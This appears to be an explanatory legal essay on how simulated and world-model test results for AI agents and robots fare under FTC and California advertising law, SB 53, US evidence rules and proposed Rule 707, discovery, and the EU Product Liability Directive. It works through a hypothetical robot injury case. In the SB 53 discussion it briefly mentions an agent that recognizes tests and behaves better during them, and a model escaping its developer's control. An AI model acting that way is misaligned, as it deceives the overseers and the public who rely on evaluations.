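The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. An advertiser without one can violate federal law even if no one proves the claim false. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation, how much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. An advertiser that says "tests prove" something must have at least the proof it claims to have.

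"Our agent passed 10,000 simulated tests" literally means only that the developer ran 10,000 tests and the agent passed them all. Logs of every run, including any failed runs that the developer repeated until the agent passed, would support that claim.

But the FTC also holds advertisers responsible for what reasonable customers infer. Many would infer that the agent is safe to use, so the developer needs evidence for that too. The 10,000 runs can help support that inference only if the developer had compared simulated results with real ones before publishing the sentence. A good safety record afterwards would not show that the developer had a reasonable basis when it published.

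In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces. The FTC said the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. A developer that claimed to have run 10,000 tests, but created them by changing the color of the furniture in 100 scenarios, would be open to the same criticism.

The second case, from 2025, concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that the company had built the tool to classify academic writing, and that testing on general content had found it only 53 percent accurate, barely better than chance. The tool may have worked well on academic writing, but Workado advertised it for much broader use. Similarly, passing 10,000 simulated shopping tasks does not show that an agent is safe to trust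 with a bank account.

Both companies settled, so no court tested the FTC's accusations. Both were also small companies making claims about accuracy, so it is less clear how the agency would treat a large developer's statements about safety. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, so the agency may soon have to decide.

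A developer could reduce its legal risk by disclosing more about its tests. For example, it could write, "In 10,000 simulated shopping tasks, the agent made no unauthorized purchases. In 200 matching real tasks, it made two." This is less impressive, but customers would learn what the developer tested and how much the simulated results differed from real ones.

### Who may demand the proof in California?

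California has its own substantiation law, section 17508 of the Business and Professions Code. It covers advertising to consumers in the state, including claims that purport to rest on factual or objective evidence and claims that compare a product's safety with that of others. Within a year of a claim's last appearance, the attorney general and certain other officials may ask the advertiser in writing for the evidence. If the answer is inadequate, they can ask a court to stop or change the claim, or they can publish information about whether it is true while protecting trade secrets.

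California law does not let customers or advocacy groups demand that a company substantiate its advertising claims. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a private group sued a company that sold homeopathic remedies, arguing that the products had no scientific basis. The group wanted the court to make King Bio prove that they worked. A California appeals court refused, holding that private plaintiffs must prove an advertisement false or misleading. It reasoned that the legislature had let only public officials demand substantiation, partly to protect advertisers from harassment.

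The attorney general could ask the developer for its logs of the 10,000 tests, its validation results and the version of the simulator it used. A customer who suspected that the tests were meaningless could not win just by pointing out that the developer had never published proof. The customer would need evidence that the claim about the tests was misleading, perhaps from running the agent on real tasks and recording its failures. A customer who sues can also request the developer's documents, though the developer may resist handing over trade secrets.

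The *King Bio* rule makes sense for a product that anyone can buy and test. It works less well when the evidence is inside a developer's private simulator, because those who must prove a claim misleading have the least access to the facts. Section 17508 refers to advertising to consumers, so it may not cover claims that a developer makes only to businesses.

### SB 53 and misleading statements about risk

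California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that develop the most powerful models. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars these developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars the largest developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

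That is 400 times the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, but the ban covers far fewer statements. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control.

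SB 53 almost certainly does not apply if the 10,000 tests checked whether an agent orders the right groceries, but it probably does if they checked whether the agent would escape and attack a power grid. The part of the law about safety frameworks could apply more widely. If a large developer's framework promised to validate every simulator against real use, and the developer skipped that step but said it had followed the framework, it would risk a violation.

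California's allegation about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles this kind of violation, but the caption of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED found that this duty did not cover the July attack, because it applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

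Legislators also weakened the ban before passing it. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer must meet both conditions, so sincere belief in a simulator is not enough. If the developer had compared the simulator with real use and reported the errors it found, the exemption would probably protect it even if its agent later caused a disaster. The claim "our agent passed 10,000 simulated tests" would be much harder to defend as reasonable if the developer knew that the agent could recognize tests and behaved better during them.

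## Which legal tests would govern world-model evidence

California's suit is about what OpenAI told the public. If a robot injured someone and its developer defended the design with simulated tests, a judge would first have to decide whether the jury could hear about those tests. No American court appears to have ruled on world-model results yet, so a hypothetical case is the easiest way to see how the existing rules would apply.

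### The robot and the doorway

A delivery robot the size of a shopping cart is traveling at 1.5 meters per second (3.4 mph) on a wet sidewalk at dusk when a woman steps out of a doorway 0.9 meters ahead. The robot knocks her down and breaks her hip. She sues the developer in federal court, arguing that it should have capped the robot's speed near doorways at 1 meter per second. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so her case depends largely on whether she can show this about the cap.

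The developer offers results from a world model. The robot hit someone twice in 20,000 simulated trips past doorways without the cap, and twice in another 20,000 with it. The developer concludes that the design was safe and that the cap would have made no difference. The developer had validated the world model by recreating 300 of the scenes on a real sidewalk with a mannequin, always in daylight and dry weather. The robot never touched the mannequin in either the simulated or the real versions of those scenes.

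### With an expert witness

If an engineer presents these results, Rule 702 applies, and the developer must show that the results are more likely than not reliable. Two collisions in 20,000 simulated trips is a rate of one in 10,000. But 300 real trials without a collision show only that the real rate is probably below 1 percent, a limit 100 times higher than the simulated rate. The engineer could describe the 300 trials to the jury but should not present one in 10,000 as the robot's real collision rate.

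The comparison of speeds has a worse problem. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react. Its stopping distance is then

d = 0.3v + v²/2a

where v is its speed and a is how hard it can brake. The table assumes braking of 3 meters per second squared on a dry sidewalk and half that on a wet one.

| Sidewalk | Stopping distance at 1.5 m/s | Stopping distance with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.83 meters | 0.47 meters |
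| Wet | 1.20 meters | 0.63 meters |

On a dry sidewalk the robot stops within 0.9 meters at either speed, so the cap looks useless, but on a wet one only the slower robot stops in time. If the world model learned mostly from recordings of dry sidewalks, it could match all 300 trials and still be wrong about the cap in the conditions that injured this woman. A judge would have good grounds to exclude the comparison, for much the same reason that the Washington court in *Sipin* rejected a simulation of occupants that relied on tests of cars. The developer could try to fix this by running new trials on wet sidewalks, with and without the cap.

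The engineer probably can't explain why the world model generated a particular movement. That should not keep the evidence out if the validation is good, because Rule 702 requires a reliable method and does not prescribe how to prove reliability. In a state court that still used the Frye test, the developer would have to show that scientists generally accept world models for estimating collision rates. The robotics studies so far give more support for using world models to rank policies than to estimate those rates.

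A judge who admitted a world model's numerical results could still exclude its video. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. A realistic video of a robot stopping smoothly for a pedestrian might persuade jurors more than the model's validation justifies.

The other side can also question an expert. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* is about an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

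### Without one

Suppose the developer calls only the technician who ran the tests, and she reads out the totals. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because it governs expert testimony and she gives no expert opinion. The hearsay rule does not clearly apply either, because it generally keeps out statements that people made outside court, and a world model is not a person.

The developer would still have to authenticate the results. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this with evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces an accurate result. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that it does, which is an easier test to meet than Rule 702's. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic system in writing, so the developer might not need a live witness to authenticate it.

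The technician's lack of expertise could therefore make the evidence easier to admit. A judge might prevent this by ruling that the totals amount to expert testimony, since Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialized knowledge. But a technician who only reads a number from a screen can say she has no opinion about it. The injured woman could likewise avoid the rules for expert testimony by typing a description of the accident into a public video generator and playing the result for the jury.

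A developer defending a serious injury claim would almost certainly hire an expert. The gap probably matters more in small civil cases and in criminal trials.

### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025, the federal committee on evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. That draft would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence when a witness testified to it. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

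The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, as Furman reported in May 2026. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). Many people also considered the exemption for simple instruments vague and unnecessary. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected to making judges apply "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards for machines. Under separate standards, the rules for AI evidence would depend on whether an expert presented it.

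Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. The committee compromised in its May 2026 redraft. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The expert would have to satisfy the judge but would not necessarily testify to the jury. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The redraft dropped the exemption for simple instruments and replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence."

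Much of the redraft's explanatory note reads as if the committee had world models in mind, although it never mentions them. It tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand";
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
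- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it;
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works.

The robot's developer would do badly on similarity because it ran all its trials on dry sidewalks. The note also says that a judge should usually find a system's process unreliable if nobody can explain it, but that an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate. It recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

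The redraft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. A world model fits that definition fairly well. A conventional crash simulator also makes predictions for a human purpose, but it is unclear whether the definition covers it. That uncertainty matters less because a judge should ask similar questions about both.

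### Should the rule-makers wait?

The Justice Department cast the only vote on the committee against publishing the 2025 draft. In its comment letter, the department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and argued that existing rules already cover the evidence that matters, according to Law360. Other commenters told the committee that there was no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

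Some critics worried that Rule 707 would let in more bad evidence by giving parties an official way to avoid calling an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation, which opposed the 2025 draft, made a version of this argument in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this." Her argument is stronger because the technician in the robot case could try to introduce her totals today without any showing under Rule 702. The May redraft also reduces the risk by ordinarily requiring an expert.

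Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense firms, raised a different concern in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, asking whether the opponent can meaningfully test the evidence at trial if no expert is available for cross-examination. The redraft does not fully solve this problem. The woman's lawyer could call her own expert or point to inconsistent outputs, but the jury might never hear the developer's expert cross-examined.

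In May the committee decided not to publish the redraft for another round of comments, and planned to discuss it with technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated then that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Because the process is so slow, a definition of AI written now could be out of date by 2029, but if the committee waits until bad evidence is common, courts will then go years without a rule.

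The committee handled this problem sensibly for deepfakes, which are fabrications that a party presents as genuine. Only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), so the committee began drafting a rule to keep in reserve. It could do the same with Rule 707, though a reserve rule would still have to go through public comment.

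The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether either rule was necessary. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which cited the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. For now, the existing rules would govern the robot case.

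### Treating the output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes to close the gap by expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI (abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, whereas the hearsay rule would usually stop the officer from repeating what a bystander said. Under his proposal, some AI output would still be admissible, because the hearsay framework already sorts reliable statements from unreliable ones.

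The robot's test results would then need an exception to the hearsay rule. The most likely one covers a company's routine business records, unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad employee's statement about a crossing accident as such a record, because its main use was in litigation. So the developer might get its ordinary pre-release tests admitted but not a simulation it ran after the woman sued. In his *Perma Research* dissent, Judge Van Graafeiland also trusted routine business records more than a program written for a lawsuit.

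But a company can keep careful records of a badly validated simulator, and the business-records exception does not directly require a low error rate. Furman's objection was more basic: the usual answer to hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's approach would also change little when an expert testifies, since experts may rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably do so. The approach seems better suited to a chatbot's remark about who committed a crime than to 20,000 robot tests. The questions in the Rule 707 redraft are more useful for the robot tests.

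### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's draft rules would give judges more discretion. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a court could require a party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the proof that it is valid and reliable. If someone presents AI-generated material without disclosing its origin, the court would presume it inadmissible. The province's Civil Rules Committee has sent the draft to the attorney general, and its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text in November 2026.

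A party would not automatically have to disclose its prompts, because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. But Lauwers warned that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence," since the wording of a prompt can distort the answer. Wording can also distort a world model's output. If the robot's developer asked for "a pedestrian walking along a sidewalk," few of the 20,000 scenes may have included anyone stepping suddenly out of a doorway.

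### What the injured woman could demand

Disclosure does not depend on Rule 707. In a federal civil case, each side can demand information that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the cost of producing the information against its likely value and consider which side has access to it. That last factor favors the woman because the developer has nearly all the evidence.

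Her lawyer would want the exact versions of the world model and the robot's policy, along with the prompts, settings and random seeds, so that an expert could rerun the tests and examine the collisions. Records of failed and abandoned runs would show whether the developer picked the best of several batches.

The instructions for scoring the videos could matter just as much. Suppose an AI judge counted a collision only when the simulated person fell, and found 2. It might have found 46 if it had also counted the times the robot brushed against a leg or a cane. The lawyer should also request the 300 matched trials, any other comparisons of the simulation with reality, and reports of earlier accidents.

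Judges already hear disputes about AI training records. In a copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and a federal judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me," according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Some simulations would be harder to obtain. Tests the developer ran before selling the robot are ordinary business records, but the law gives considerable protection to work a company does to prepare for a lawsuit. An expert who will testify must disclose the facts or data he considered, while a consultant who won't testify usually doesn't have to disclose anything. The developer could therefore have a consultant run ten simulations of the accident and show its testifying expert only the best one. The woman's lawyer should ask the expert who chose the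 runs and whether he knew of others.

The developer must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which would be soon after the accident. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from her, and nothing can replace them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable. But federal procedure does not generally require a company to save random seeds years before anyone is hurt. If the developer never recorded them, she may be unable to repeat the tests, although she can use that to attack their reliability. If another company owns the world model, her lawyer could subpoena that company, but it might already have retired the version that the developer used.

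### How a protective order works

The developer will probably object that the model and its test records are trade secrets. In federal civil cases, courts usually respond by restricting who sees such material rather than letting the developer withhold it entirely. A party that shows good cause can get a protective order, which typically limits the most sensitive material to the other side's lawyers and approved experts, who sign a promise to use it only in that case. An expert may have to work on a secure computer, and the lawyers may have to file confidential passages under seal.

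The dispute over DNA software was mostly about reading source code. An expert would learn very little from reading a world model's weights, because they are billions of unlabeled numbers. She needs to run the model on scenes she chooses, such as the same doorway on a wet sidewalk, and keep copies of the results. Federal procedure lets a party ask to test or sample relevant electronic information, so a judge could order this testing, but a party has no automatic right to it. The order should also settle who pays for the computing time. Baker Botts, a law firm, advises lawyers to raise AI discovery issues early and to address them in protective orders where appropriate.

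A protective order can also keep safety information from people outside the lawsuit. If the woman's expert finds that the world model underestimates collisions on wet sidewalks, the order may stop him from warning other customers or testifying about it in another case. Her lawyer could ask for an exception that lets the expert report a danger to regulators.

### If the robot had injured her in Europe

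The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would give the woman two advantages that she lacks in an American court. It applies to products that a company puts on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member countries to write it into national law. The directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. A robot that the developer sold in November 2026 would still fall under the old rules from 1985.

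Her first advantage is access to evidence. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as long as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. Medical records and a witness to the collision might be enough. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The directive doesn't mention world models, but test logs that the developer cites to prove the robot safe would likely count as relevant. This disclosure rule is a bigger change in countries such as Germany, where parties traditionally have much less power to obtain each other's documents than in the United States.

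She can also benefit from presumptions. Normally she must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. But the court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- she shows that the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

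An American judge can also penalize a party that disobeys a disclosure order. The judge can usually choose the penalty, and one option is to treat a disputed fact as proved.

Another presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The woman then needs to show only that the robot was likely defective, or that a defect likely caused her injury, and the court must presume whichever of these she could not fully prove. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as one source of such complexity. In *Lliuya*, by contrast, missing data counted against the claimant.

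The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and world-model results might help it do so. But 40,000 simulated trips on mostly dry sidewalks would be weak evidence about trips on wet sidewalks, and the directive does not require a court to accept the results.

Simulation could also hurt the developer. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. Member countries may remove this defense in some circumstances. As world models improve, developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have found a dangerous behavior before the accident.

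### Evidence to keep before anyone is injured

A developer that waits for a lawsuit may no longer be able to repeat its tests. In the table, "Law" marks an existing legal duty, and "Inference" marks a practice that no general rule requires but that follows from the cases and proposals above. The EU's automated-vehicle rules already require some of these practices.

| Subject | Evidence | Status |
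|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | World-model, policy and judge versions, with prompts, settings and random seeds | Law: preserve relevant records once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Inference: save them for every test that supports a safety claim |
| Reproducibility | A log of all runs, including failed, repeated and abandoned ones | Law: disclose it in US discovery if it is relevant, proportional and not privileged. Inference: create the log before testing begins |
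| Reproducibility | The videos and the instructions for scoring them | Law: same disclosure duty. Inference: keep enough videos for people to check the AI judge |
| Expert challenge | A testifying expert's opinions, reasons, and the facts or data considered | Law: federal civil procedure generally requires a written report from an expert hired for the case |
| Expert challenge | A working copy on which the opponent's expert can run new scenes | Law: a judge may order testing, but there is no automatic right. Inference: offer it under a protective order |
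| Expert challenge | An explanation of the tests that a nonspecialist can follow | Law: an EU court may require one under the new directive. Inference: write it before release |
| Assumptions | Matched real trials in conditions like those of the accident, with the error rate | Law: Rule 702 requires a reliable basis but does not name a method. Inference: matched trials are the best way to provide one |
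| Assumptions | A record of what the training data and scenes left out, such as wet sidewalks or people with canes | Law: no general duty to compile one in advance. Inference: state these limits wherever the results appear |
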